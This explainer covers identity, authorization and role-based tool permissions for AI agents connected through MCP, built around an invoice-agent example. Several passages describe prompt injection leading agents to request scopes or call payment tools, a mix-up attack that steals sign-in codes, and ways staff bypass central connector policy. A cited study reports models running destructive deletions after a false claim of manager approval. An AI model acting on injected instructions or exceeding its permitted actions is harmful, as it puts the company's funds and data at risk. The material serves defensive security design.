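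In Entra, a template called the agent identity blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for every agent made from it. The agents have no passwords or keys of their own. If the company ran ten invoice agents from one blueprint, an administrator could disable all ten together, but anyone who stole the blueprint's credentials might be able to act as any of them.

Some older systems accept only user accounts, so Entra can also give an agent a user account. Microsoft says that Entra's audit logs don't separate agents from other identities by default, and that actions by an agent's user account appear as actions by a user. Someone reading only the audit log could therefore mistake the agent for an employee. Investigators can look up the account's type or check the sign-in logs, which do identify agents.

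### From registration to retirement

An agent with its own identity can outlast the project it was built for and the person who asked for it. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent identity: registered, active, suspended and retired.

Registration should record the agent's owner, purpose, permitted tools and authorized users. For agents in particular, Surapani and colleagues add the model, the source of its instructions, its memory, its right to start sub-agents and when it needs human approval. Maya's company might name the head of accounts payable as the owner, since that person can judge whether the agent is still needed and what it should do.

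In the documentation for its China cloud, which may differ from the global service, Microsoft splits this responsibility between a technical owner, who manages settings and credentials, and a business sponsor, who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether it should continue. Every new agent identity there must have a sponsor, but an owner is optional. On its general page, Microsoft says only that an agent "can have" a sponsor.

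If a sponsor leaves the organization, the system passes the role to that person's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* and its China-cloud edition. This keeps someone responsible for the agent, but the new sponsor may never have used it. The handover would be a good time to ask whether the company still needs the agent. Microsoft also accepts certain groups as sponsors, which helps with continuity but can leave each member assuming that someone else is overseeing the agent.

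An agent's registration can go out of date while the agent is active, even if no one installs new code. An agent approved to read a calendar might later gain access to email or payments, or a connector's operator might change what a tool does. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval, or new limits, when the tools change or the agent gains the right to delegate to others.

Suspension should stop an agent from acting while the company finds out what happened. Surapani and colleagues list events that should lead a company to withdraw access, and those events call for different responses:

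- A leaked credential, a detected prompt injection, tampering with the agent's memory or an abnormal pattern of calls should lead to immediate suspension. If Maya's agent usually pays ten suppliers a day and suddenly tries to pay sixty, it is better to delay some invoices than to wait for proof of an attack.
- A new model or a rewritten set of instructions should lead to a review before the agent resumes work, since the agent may now behave differently under the same name.
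- A finished or cancelled task should end the authority granted for that task. The agent itself can stay active if it has other work.

An agent should also be suspended if it loses its responsible owner and nobody takes over. Otherwise, an alarm could go off with no one able to say whether the agent's behaviour was expected.

Microsoft says Entra policies can automatically block agents based on the level of risk Entra detects. The policies apply when an agent requests a token, so they don't by themselves revoke a token the agent already has. Administrators can also disable one agent, a blueprint and all its agents, or every agent in the organization. Microsoft warns that disabling every agent can break other products and push teams towards less transparent kinds of application identity.

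When an agent is permanently retired, South argues in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, its identity and permissions should be removed from every connected system, because a forgotten account could give an attacker a way back in. Surapani and colleagues warn against confusing revocation with deletion, since investigators may still need the records. A company can satisfy both by removing the accounts and permissions but keeping the registration and logs. It may have to remove some accounts by hand. Microsoft says that when an administrator deletes an Entra agent, any user account made for it stays in the directory. The account can't sign in, but Entra doesn't mark it as disabled or deleted.

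None of this applies to an agent that nobody registered. Surapani and colleagues argue that burdensome rules drive people to build agents in secret, so registering an agent has to be easier than avoiding registration. If Maya can paste in her password in a minute but has to wait six weeks for an agent identity, she may well use the password.

### Do agents need new identity standards?

NIST argues that the industry should build on the identity standards it already has. It says agents make the old problems of shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive permissions more urgent. Kasselman and colleagues also favor existing standards. They treat an agent as another workload and propose no new protocol, warning that separate inventions would produce incompatible systems and duplicate work. Their employers include Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the identity companies Okta and Ping Identity,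 some of which have an obvious interest in existing standards. According to the draft's document page, the workload identity working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. The text can still change and isn't yet a standard.

The evidence for this position is strongest where a company controls most of what is involved. South agrees that existing methods work when one agent uses several tools under the same identity provider and the user is present. NIST's project also starts in a setting the company controls. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose to test existing standards inside enterprises and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. They also ask what information an agent's identity must include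 and whether it should change with each task, so NIST had not settled these basic questions when it published the paper.

South says problems begin when agents work across organizations or pass tasks to one another. Suppose a supplier's agent contacts Maya's agent about an unpaid invoice. The supplier can verify its own agent by checking the machine it runs on, but Maya's company has no access to that machine. Her company can't rely on the agent's SPIFFE name unless it trusts the supplier's system for issuing such names. South discusses linking organizations' identity systems and giving agents portable identities that they would prove with their own cryptographic keys. Surapani and colleagues consider portable identities promising but immature. It is still unclear who may vouch for an agent and how quickly other companies would learn that its authority had ended.

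Kasselman and colleagues describe a method for companies that already trust each other. The agent exchanges its token for a grant that the other company's authorization server accepts, then uses the grant to get a token from that server. This could work between Maya's company and a regular supplier, but it doesn't help much with an agent from a company she has never dealt with. In a comment on NIST's post, someone from Hushmesh, which is developing an alternative, argues that such cases need a new foundation, because each company would otherwise have to rely on the other's administrators, keys and infrastructure.

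The existing standards allow incompatible choices about where a token names the agent. Jones and colleagues put the agent's name in `act`, whereas Kasselman and colleagues put it in `client_id`, a field for the software that requested the token. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that the specifications don't define a consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token. A payments service that checks only `act` could therefore miss the agent's name in a valid token. Fixing this requires an agreement on how to use the existing fields, not a new identity system.

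The task itself is harder to represent. Surapani and colleagues say there is no widely adopted vocabulary for describing a person's approved task in a form that services can enforce. A scope such as `email.send` doesn't identify the intended recipient or the reason for the message. Kasselman and colleagues' specification leaves out how to translate a task into the permissions it needs. With existing standards, the payments service can establish that Maya's agent is calling on her behalf, but not that she wanted this supplier paid.

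## How a connector is authorized

The payments service needs a token it can trust to verify that Maya's agent is calling on her behalf. MCP offers two ways for a connector to get one. In the standard flow, each employee signs in to each service and consents to the connection. Under Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension for organizations, the company's identity provider controls which employees may connect, and employees don't see a separate consent screen for each service.

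### The standard flow

MCP takes its authorization rules from OAuth, which divides the work among three parties. The client in Maya's host requests tokens from an authorization server, which signs Maya in and issues them. The client then presents the tokens to the MCP server, which accepts or refuses them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the version dated 28 July 2026, lets the payments provider run the authorization server itself or leave that to someone else.

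When Maya first connects the payments server, her client has no token. It sends a request anyway, and the server refuses it:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://payments.company.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="payments.read"
```

The 401 response means that the caller needs a valid token. It also includes the scope that the request requires and the address of a document about the server. That document identifies the responsible authorization server. The client then fetches the authorization server's description, which lists the addresses for signing in and requesting tokens.

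The client has to check that this description belongs to the authorization server it was looking for. For example, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to reject a document on an attacker's site that names an honest server as its issuer. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that a fixed procedure also means the agent doesn't have to infer the address, which it could be tricked into getting wrong. The procedure doesn't protect Maya if she connects a malicious MCP server, because that server can name its own authorization server.

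The authorization server also has to know which application is requesting access. In the recommended method, the application's ID is a web address where its developer publishes a short document. The document gives the application's name and the addresses to which the authorization server may send Maya's browser after she signs in. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that the document alone can't prevent another program from impersonating an application that receives the server's reply on the user's own computer.

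Next, the client opens Maya's browser at the sign-in page. Its request names the payments server and the scopes it wants, and includes a cryptographic fingerprint of a secret it has just generated. Maya signs in on that page, so the agent never handles her password. If she consents, the authorization server returns her browser to the client with a code. The client checks which issuer the code came from, sends the code back with the original secret, and receives an access token. This protection, known as PKCE, prevents a thief from using a stolen code without the secret. The client may also get a refresh token.

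From then on, the client attaches the access token to every request. The server checks that the token is valid, unexpired and meant for this server, and that its scopes cover the operation. An invalid token produces another 401, and a token whose scopes are too narrow should produce a 403.

Maya's consent is a grant, not an approval, so the flow never asks her about a particular invoice.

Authorization is optional in MCP. Under the protocol's rules, local servers should take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings on the computer where they run. In practice, those settings often hold a static key.

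### Why a token should work at only one service

Suppose the accounting and payments servers at Maya's company use the same authorization server. Her client sends an accounting token to the accounting server with every request, so anyone who runs or breaks into that server can copy the token. If the payments server accepted any valid token from the authorization server, that person could try the copy there. Scopes would offer only partial protection, because both services might use the same scope label, such as `write`.

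MCP therefore requires a token to have one intended recipient, called its audience. The client names that recipient in a field called `resource`, both when it sends Maya to sign in and when it requests the token. The authorization server then has to write the audience into the token. According to Model Context Protocol, not every authorization server supports this, but the client must send the field regardless. The MCP server must reject a token meant for any other service.

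The same rule applies when the payments server calls the bank's system. It must not pass on the token it received from Maya's client. It needs a separate token from the bank's authorization server, because accepting tokens made for other services would bring back the same vulnerability. The company should ask what that second token allows. If the payments server uses one powerful bank credential for every caller, the bank can't tell Maya's requests from anyone else's, and only the payments server's own checks keep her within her limits.

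A thief who steals a token whose audience is the payments server can still use it at that server. The rules therefore recommend short-lived access tokens, which limit how long a stolen token works. For applications that can't keep a secret, such as many desktop programs, the authorization server must also replace each refresh token when the client uses it.

### Why static keys are worse

A static key is a credential, such as an API key or a personal access token, that a person creates once and a program sends with every request. Static keys are popular because the connector works as soon as someone pastes the key into a settings file, without the flow described above.

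If ten clerks share one payments key and one of them leaves, the company has to replace the key for the other nine or let the former employee keep a working copy. The service also can't identify whose agent made a payment. Many keys carry all the permissions of the account that created them and never expire, so a thief can use a leaked key until someone notices and revokes it. An access token that expires after an hour limits the thief to that hour, unless the refresh token has leaked too.

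Companies have handed out such keys because the alternatives were poor. In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, Bil Harmer, the security chief of the database company Supabase, recalls that to use Supabase through Claude, either a user had to be an owner of the organization's account or the company had to give everyone on the team a personal access token.

OAuth alone doesn't make a connector secure, since the Drift attackers used stolen OAuth tokens. A static key that expires in a week and can only read one folder is safer than a token with broad scopes and a refresh token that lasts for months. OAuth's advantage is that expiry, scopes and withdrawal for a single user are part of the normal procedure, whereas with static keys they depend on what each service offers. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on machine identities, concedes that OAuth is harder to operate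 but recommends it for any MCP server that handles user-specific data, production systems or privileged actions, at least two of which apply to an invoice agent.

### Requests for extra scopes during a task

MCP's step-up authorization lets an agent start with some of its scopes and get others when it needs them. Maya's agent could start with `payments.read`, which is enough to check whether an invoice has already been paid. When it first tries to create a payment, the server returns a 403 error that lists the missing scope. The client sends Maya back to the authorization server to consent to the wider access, gets a new token and retries the call.

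The new token should cover the old scopes as well as the new one. Otherwise the agent could gain the right to create payments but lose the right to read them, and have to ask Maya again. To avoid such repeated requests, a server that refuses an operation should list all the scopes the operation needs, and clients should give up after a few failed attempts. An agent that works on its own behalf at night may simply stop, since nobody is there to consent.

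Starting with a few scopes is better than requesting everything at once, but scopes still accumulate because the flow doesn't revoke them when the tasks that needed them end. A prompt injection can also trigger a request for a new scope. If a supplier's email leads the agent to attempt a change of bank details, Maya may see a genuine consent page from her payments service for the scope that the attacker needs. The page can show what access the agent is requesting, but not the email that led to the request.

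### How the rules changed

The first release of MCP, in November 2024, had no authorization rules, so each developer chose their own method. Four later versions developed the current authorization flow.

| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The first rules based on OAuth |
| June 2025 | Servers must state which authorization server they rely on; clients must state which server a token is for |
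| November 2025 | Servers can ask for extra scopes during a task; applications can identify themselves through a published document |
| July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer of a sign-in response and keep separate credentials for each issuer; the older automatic registration is on its way out |

According to Descope (2025), a company that sells sign-in software, the March 2025 rules let a client use default addresses if it found no published sign-in details. The June version replaced those defaults with the server's own document. It also introduced the `resource` field to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

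The July 2026 issuer check addresses mix-up attacks. Say Maya adds a currency-conversion connector that, unknown to her, belongs to an attacker. When she connects it, the attacker's authorization server redirects her browser to the real sign-in page of her payments service. She signs in, and the payments service returns a code. Her client is still connecting the converter, so it sends the attacker the code and the PKCE secret meant to protect it. The attacker can then try to exchange the code for a payments token.

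With the check, the sign-in response includes its issuer's name. The client compares that name with the converter's authorization server, finds the payments one instead, and stops before sending the code anywhere. Model Context Protocol describes the attack as more prevalent in MCP than elsewhere because one client typically connects to many servers.

The protection still has a gap because the rules recommend, but don't yet require, that authorization servers include their name in the response. If the payments service leaves its name out, and the attacker's server hasn't announced that it sends one, the client has nothing to compare and may proceed. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later version, but until then Maya's company depends on its honest suppliers to send it.

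A second change in July concerns the credentials a client receives when it registers with an authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to store them under the issuer's name and never use them with another issuer. If the payments server later names a different authorization server, the client has to register again. Without this rule, an attacker who altered the payments server's document could direct the client to a false authorization server and collect the credentials it had used with the real one.

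The July version also deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, in which an application registers itself automatically and receives a new ID. Developers have at least twelve months before it can be removed from the protocol.

Older servers may lack these protections. One built before June 2025 may accept tokens meant for other services, and an authorization server that predates the 2026 rules may not name itself in its responses. Newer servers may have gaps too. WorkOS, which sells authorization software, reports that many implementations still omit the `resource` field and the server's audience check, though both have been compulsory since June 2025. Maya's company can test the audience check by sending the payments server a valid accounting token, which the server should reject with a 401 error.

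In *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, the security company Tigera approves of the 2026 changes but points out that they strengthen only how a client authenticates to a server. They leave agent identity, delegation, audit and the authorization of individual requests to each organization.

### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

In the standard flow, employees decide which services to connect. This suits an individual connecting a calendar better than a company connecting a payments system. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, each new employee has to authorize every service by hand, security staff can't enforce a single policy, and the company has to withdraw access service by service when somebody leaves. An employee may also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. People who see many consent pages tend to stop reading them, which the Agentic AI Foundation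 calls consent fatigue.

If all 500 people at Maya's company used all four connectors in one application, the standard flow would require 500 × 4 = 2,000 consents, plus four more for each new employee. With Enterprise-Managed Authorization, administrators maintain four connector policies and don't need to add one when someone joins.

Four policies might take twelve pieces of configuration, since connecting Notion, for example, requires Notion's own administrator, an Okta administrator and a Claude administrator. The number of tokens doesn't fall, because each employee's client still gets its own token for each connector. The more important gain for Maya's company is that it can restrict the policy for the payments connector to the accounts-payable group, since most of the 500 employees shouldn't have that connector at all.

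Parecki, now director of identity standards at the identity company Okta, proposed the extension in June 2025, as recorded in Parecki (2025), in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*. It has been stable since 18 June 2026, when it was announced by Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. The flow goes like this:

1. Maya signs in to the host through her company's identity provider, and the client keeps the proof of that sign-in.
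2. When the client needs the payments server, it asks the identity provider for an assertion addressed to that server's authorization server.
3. The identity provider applies the company's policy, which may depend on Maya's group, her role or the conditions of her sign-in. If the policy forbids access, the client gets nothing it could trade for a token.
4. If the policy allows access, the identity provider issues a signed statement called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed claims.)
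5. The client gives the ID-JAG to the payments service's authorization server, which checks it and returns an ordinary access token.
6. The client calls the payments server with that token, exactly as in the standard flow.

The payments service still decides what its token allows. Atlassian, for example, validates the company's assertion and then issues its own scoped token. Notion gives Claude the same access the employee already has there. The assertion identifies Maya and the application she uses, but it doesn't show whether she or her invoice agent started a call. Identifying the agent requires a delegated token, which token exchange can produce.

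An authorization server that accepts assertions has to be strict about who signed them. Anthropic's instructions for connector developers list nine checks, including the issuer, the signature, the intended recipient, the expiry time and whether anyone has already used the assertion. They require the server to compare the issuer's whole address. Anyone who runs an identity provider can put any email address into an assertion, so a service that trusted the email address alone might let an outsider in as Maya.

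The same instructions describe a variant, still in beta, in which Claude issues the assertion instead of the company's identity provider. The assertion confirms that Maya is a current member of the company's Claude organization but doesn't include her groups. Atlassian's *Configure enterprise-managed authentication* offers customers both options. The variant is easier to set up, but the identity provider no longer applies a policy to each connector, and that per-connector policy was the main reason for the extension.

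### Who supports it

The extension works only if the identity provider, the application and the connector's authorization server all support it. Support among identity providers is still narrow. Okta is the only one that works with the extension in Claude, according to Slack, and the search company Exa also supports only Okta for its own connector. Customers have asked for Microsoft Entra, but Atlassian's *Add Microsoft Entra ID Supportability for Enterprise Managed Authentication* records that nobody has formally tested Entra with Atlassian's server.

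Anthropic's Claude, Claude Code and Cowork support the extension, as does Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code. Anthropic lists ten connectors that companies can manage this way in Claude: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Granola, Linear, Notion, Slack and Supabase. Other providers can add support, as Exa has done.

None of the ten is an accounting or payments service. Maya's company could manage its documents centrally if it kept them in Notion, but the calculation with four policies assumes that its other three suppliers also adopt the extension. Some older servers would need changes first. A server without any authorization never requires a token, so the client has no reason to present an assertion. Claude's version also doesn't support Dynamic Client Registration, because the identity provider writes a fixed application ID into every assertion.

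Employees can also bypass the central policy by adding personal connectors. Another way around it exists if the company leaves ordinary browser sign-in on alongside the managed sign-in, because Claude then asks users to sign in individually if the managed sign-in fails. This keeps people working when the identity provider has a problem, but central control matters more for a payments connector. Anthropic lets administrators require that a connector use only the identity provider, and Maya's company should do so for payments.

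### How quickly access ends

When a company withdraws an employee's access at the identity provider, the client immediately stops getting new assertions, but it can keep using an access token it already has for as long as the token is valid. This is because the client contacts the identity provider to get an assertion, then calls the MCP server directly with the access token. This flow, described on the extension's official page, doesn't support the same page's claim that the change takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients".

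Suppose Maya's client receives a payments token at 10:00 that is valid for 60 minutes, and the company removes her at 10:05. If the payments service makes no further check, the agent can keep paying suppliers until 11:00, 55 minutes after her removal. If the company had removed her just after 10:00, the gap would have been almost 60 minutes. An assertion issued moments before her removal could extend the gap slightly past 60 minutes, since the client might still exchange it for a new token afterward, though Claude's assertions expire within a minute.

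The companies that run the extension describe how access ends more carefully than the official page does. Anthropic tells developers that tokens already issued stay valid, so a removed user can keep access until the token expires. At Notion, a connection can last up to eight hours, and an administrator who wants to end it sooner has to disconnect the person in Notion itself. Exa says that when a company switches the feature off, new connections stop at once and open sessions end "shortly after".

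In an hour, the agent could make four payments of 5,000 euros and use up its whole daily limit. With eight-hour tokens the loss could be larger, because a token issued at 18:00 remains valid until 02:00 and so spans two daily limits, a total of 40,000 euros.

Even so, the extension improves on the standard flow. In the standard flow, a refresh token from the payments service can keep the agent working after the company closes Maya's account, because the company's identity provider takes no part in renewing access. Under the extension, Anthropic tells developers not to issue refresh tokens. The client needs a new assertion from the identity provider for each new access token, so a removed employee's access ends when the current token expires.

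A company can also make its tokens expire sooner. Anthropic argues that this doesn't reduce productivity, because tokens are renewed without the user's involvement. But it makes the agents more dependent on the identity provider. If all 2,000 connections were in constant use, hour-long tokens would require 2,000 renewals an hour, and five-minute tokens would require 24,000. With five-minute tokens, a ten-minute outage would stop every agent that had no other way to sign in. To end Maya's access immediately, either the payments service must check on each call whether she is still allowed in, or an administrator must revoke her token there. Stopping an agent in the middle of a task raises further problems.

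### What the identity provider doesn't see

Model Context Protocol advertises "one auditable trail across every connector" as a benefit of the extension. The trail records access decisions. At 10:00, the identity provider can record that Maya's client requested access to the payments server and that the policy allowed it. The client then sends its calls to the server without copying the identity provider, which therefore has no record of how many payments the agent made, to whom or for how much.

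Obot's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization Shows MCP Is Growing Up* describes the extension as determining only whether a given user can access a given MCP server. A payment of 3,200 euros to the right supplier and one of 4,900 euros to a fraudster would leave the same entry in the identity provider's log. The identity provider can't enforce the 5,000-euro limit either, because it never receives the amount. The host, a gateway on the way to the server, or the payments service has to enforce the limit and record what the agent did.

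## How roles decide which tools an agent can use

After the identity provider lets Maya's client connect to the payments server, the company still has to decide which of the server's tools her agent may use. Companies usually decide this by role. The server might offer tools for looking up old payments, creating and cancelling payments, and exporting suppliers' bank details, but a clerk's agent needs only some of them.

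### From a job to a set of tools

In Anthropic's enterprise version of Claude, plugins equip Claude for a job, custom roles determine which groups of staff may use which connectors, and settings within a role turn individual tools on or off.

A plugin bundles skills, commands, sub-agents and connectors for one kind of work. Anthropic offers ready-made collections for functions such as law and finance. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list a Salesforce plugin, in beta since September, with 37 sales skills. Maya's company could build its own plugin from its invoice-matching procedure and the four connectors the job needs. The plugin would contain most of a role interface, but not the permissions.

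Administrators can require a plugin, install it by default, offer it or hide it, and on Enterprise plans they can choose a different setting for each group. If someone belongs to two groups with different settings, the more permissive one applies. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* explains that groups are used here to give teams the tools they need, "not to act as a security boundary". Hiding the accounts-payable plugin from the marketing group therefore wouldn't reliably keep marketing staff from using the payments connector.

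Custom roles are the control meant for that. An administrator creates a role, assigns it to a group and gives each connector one of three settings, which Anthropic defines as follows:

- **Always allow:** Claude can use the connector's tools, and members may choose to skip the confirmation before each call.
- **Needs approval:** Claude can use the tools, but members have to confirm every call.
- **Blocked:** Claude can neither see the tools nor call them.

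The administrator can also choose a setting for each tool. In an example from Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*, a role allows only the search tool in Jira, a program for tracking work. Members with that role can search for tickets through Claude, but if they ask Claude to create a ticket, it replies that it has no tool for that. Maya's company could let its accounts-payable role look up and create payments, require approval for changes to bank details, and block exports.

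Anthropic's pages from April 2026 can mislead administrators today. Custom roles arrived on 9 April and at first covered features such as web search. *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced them together with switches for individual tools, but those switches applied to the whole organization. The *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide*, from the same month, therefore says, "There is no per-group connector control." That changed on 28 May, when Anthropic extended custom roles to connectors and their individual tools.

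The controls still have gaps. They apply only on Enterprise plans, and only to members whose role type is "Custom", so an administrator with a built-in role keeps access to every connector that company-wide policy allows. Because Anthropic's servers enforce the settings, they don't cover connectors that people run on their own machines. They also don't cover Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, when a company runs it on another provider's platform. For those deployments, Anthropic offers similar locks that administrators install on each device.

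When Anthropic switches on connector permissions for an organization, every existing role starts with "Always allow" for all connectors, so that nobody loses access. New roles start with "Needs approval". If Maya's company created its accounts-payable role in April, before the switch, that role restricts no connectors until somebody edits it.

These roles also belong to people. Claude gets the payments tools through Maya's role. This works while Claude acts for her, but an agent with its own account needs its own role. Atlassian lists agent identities with role-based access as "coming soon".

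### How OpenAI divides the decision

OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* separates three settings for connectors, which OpenAI calls apps. Role access determines who can use an app, actions determine what the app can do, and permissions determine when ChatGPT asks before acting. So Maya's role could give her the payments app while the company keeps the action that creates payments switched off. The outside service also applies its own authorization.

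A plugin in ChatGPT inherits the limits of the apps it requires. If Maya's role excludes the payments app, installing a payments plugin doesn't give it to her. Plugins that contain only skills are harder to restrict. An administrator can choose which roles get one automatically, but once the workspace has enabled it, other eligible members can use it even if their role shows it as disabled. Roles are therefore not a reliable way to keep a written procedure confidential.

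When a connector gains new actions, ChatGPT's administrators can also choose whether to enable all of them, only those that read, or none. This addresses a weakness described in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which found that almost all MCP hosts make new tools available as soon as a server adds them. A role that allows every action on a connector can therefore gain permissions without anyone at the company changing it. GitHub's official server already offered more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files.

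### The intersection rule

Maya's agent should be able to do something only if Maya, the agent, the connector and company policy all allow it. Written as sets, the agent's effective permission E is the intersection of four sets:

E = U ∩ A ∩ C ∩ P

U is what Maya, the user, may do. A is what the company allows this agent to do for anyone it serves, C is what the connector can do with its tools and token, and P is what company policy permits any agent to do. Take six operations on payments and suppliers:

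| Operation | Maya (U) | Agent (A) | Connector (C) | Policy (P) | Effective (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Create a small payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Cancel a payment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Release a large payment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete a supplier | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Export bank details | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

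Each set contains five of the six operations, but the agent can perform only two when it works for Maya. The agent is allowed to release large payments because it also works for the head of accounts payable. Maya isn't allowed to release them, so the agent can't release one for her.

If every call passes through all four checks, and each check blocks what its own set leaves out, only the operations in all four sets get through, so no single system has to calculate the intersection. If the payments server doesn't check which user the agent is working for, Maya's set no longer limits her agent, and it can release large payments. The same gap would let the temporary worker get purchase orders through Claude in Slack.

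In ChatGPT, access to an app doesn't override a member's permissions in the system behind it, according to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*. That holds when members connect their own accounts, but it may not when an administrator connects one account for everybody.

When a control has more than two settings, the strictest one applies. If Maya's role allows a tool without approval and company policy requires approval, Claude requires approval.

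### When roles add up

The intersection rule combines different kinds of limits. It leaves open what happens when one person has several roles, and the usual answer there is the opposite. Anthropic gives a member the most permissive setting that any of their roles contains for each tool, then applies the stricter of that result and company policy. With the settings ordered from "Blocked" through "Needs approval" to "Always allow", the calculation is:

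result = min(company policy, max(role 1, role 2, …))

This can defeat separation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive job so that no one person can complete it. Suppose Maya's company splits the work on payments above the agent's limit between a preparer, who enters the payment, and a releaser, who checks it and sends it to the bank. The preparing role allows `prepare_payment` and blocks `release_payment`, and the releasing role does the reverse. Maya has the preparing role. When a releaser goes on holiday, an administrator adds Maya to the releasing group as well.

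Both tools are now open to her, because a block in one role doesn't cancel permission from another. They are open to Claude too when it works for her, so one successful prompt injection could lead it to enter a false payment and release it. Changing the company-wide policy for `release_payment` doesn't solve the problem neatly:

| Company policy for `release_payment` | Maya's result with both roles | Effect on the second check |
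|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Always allow | Maya's agent can release what it prepared |
| Needs approval | Needs approval | Maya confirms the release of her own payment |
| Blocked | Blocked | Nobody can release payments through Claude |

The last setting might still be the best one, because releasers would have to work in the payment system itself, where the company can apply its own rules.

If the strictest role took precedence, the separation would be protected, but Maya couldn't do her ordinary job. Each of her two roles blocks the tool that the other allows, so she would lose both. A basic role for all 500 employees that blocked payments would also override every specialist role that allowed them. Anthropic describes adding roles together as a deliberate choice that lets a company put special permissions on top of a common base. OpenAI also adds roles together, so "Off" in one ordinary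 role doesn't remove what another role grants.

Both companies make exceptions where they want a restriction to hold. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a special role for members who need extra security, can restrict network features even if another role grants them. Claude Cowork has a company-wide approval setting for tools that write, where Anthropic says "the most restrictive layer wins". Neither exception provides the rule Maya's company needs, that one person may hold both roles but not use both on the same payment.

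That rule has to be attached to the payment. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents agents may rely on, applies this kind of rule to publishing. The author of a version can't publish it, even if they are otherwise entitled to approve documents. The interface that changes the document's status checks this, so a faulty or malicious application can't skip it. If the payments service did the same, Maya could release a colleague's payment but not her own. The service would also have to treat Maya and her agent as one party. Otherwise she could prepare a payment and have the agent release it under its own name.

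In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that can extend themselves, an agent can grant permissions to agents it has started, but never to itself. By contrast, Claude administrators with full rights over identity and access can edit their own role to widen their permissions, so Anthropic advises reserving those rights for trusted staff. GitHub's *Delegate AI controls management to members of your enterprise* describes a narrower option that lets some people view the settings for agents and connectors but not change them.

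Claude's role editor warns administrators when two roles give a connector different settings, and another page shows a member's combined permissions and which role supplies each one. But an administrator who adds Maya to a group in the company's identity provider may not open either page, and so may miss a bad combination.

### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

A role can limit an agent by keeping a tool off the list the model sees or by rejecting the agent's call to it. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes OneManCompany, a research system that uses the first method. It organizes agents like a company's staff and packages each agent's role, instructions, skills and tools as a "Talent", which is close to a role interface. Some tools are open to every agent, while others require a permission in the agent's profile, a particular role or a place on a list of named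 users. For example, a code reviewer gets the review tool and a designer gets the design tools.

OneManCompany applies these rules when it assembles the model's input and includes descriptions of only the tools the agent is authorized to use, so the reviewer's model never receives a description of the design tools. Yu and colleagues report that the system completed 84.67% of the tasks in a software-development benchmark, but this result does not show how well the restrictions withstand an attack.

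Hiding tools saves tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and makes the model less likely to pick the wrong tool. The descriptions of GitHub's 90-odd tools took up more than 46,000 tokens. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) compares six ways of choosing which tools to show a model at each step, with the aim of making agents more reliable and efficient. But a filter that picks tools by relevance doesn't control access, because it could hide a tool the agent is allowed to use and show one it isn't allowed to use.

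Even a tool list filtered by authorization doesn't block calls by itself. If a supplier's email contains the name `release_payment` and plausible inputs, the model could write a call to that tool without having seen its description. The call will run if the host passes it on and the server accepts it. The design in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) therefore filters the list first and then denies unexpected calls at a second check. Claude's mobile app also hides blocked tools from the model, and Anthropic's servers reject any calls to them.

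*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) instead lets every member of an organization discover all its published tools, but uses roles and organizational boundaries to limit who can run them. An agent that can see the release tool could tell Maya that her payment is ready for someone to release. If the tool were hidden, the agent might not know that this step exists. The drawback is that a model may attempt calls that are bound to fail, though each refused call leaves a record that can alert the company to an injection or a badly designed role.

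Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested what happens when forbidden tools stay within reach. Their system, Skilder, first shows an agent a short catalogue of roles. The agent "learns" a role to get its instructions and tools, and Skilder refuses calls to tools outside the roles learned so far. In one test, a user got ordinary support from the agent, then claimed that a manager had approved the deletion of some accounts. Six models faced this request ten times each under four arrangements:

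| How the tools reached the model | Could the agent reach the deletion tools? | Trials in which a destructive call ran |
|---|---|---|
| One list of all tools | Yes | 23 of 60 |
| A coordinator with four specialist agents | Yes, through a specialist | 3 of 60 |
| A coordinator with only the permitted specialist | No | 0 of 60 |
| Skilder, limited to the support role | No | 0 of 60 |

Specialist instructions prevented most of the harm, but only removing the route to the tools prevented all of it. Skilder did no better here than the coordinator with a restricted set of specialists, so the result is stronger evidence for limiting tools by role than for Skilder as a product.

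A model that behaves well can make an unsafe setup look safe. In another test, a security manager asked for a fraud check along with two steps that broke company rules, including an export of personal data. With every tool on the agent's list, Claude Opus 4.7 handled all ten trials correctly, while the other five models together handled 2 of 50 correctly. A company that tested only Opus might have concluded that it didn't need role limits, then discovered that it did after switching to a cheaper model.

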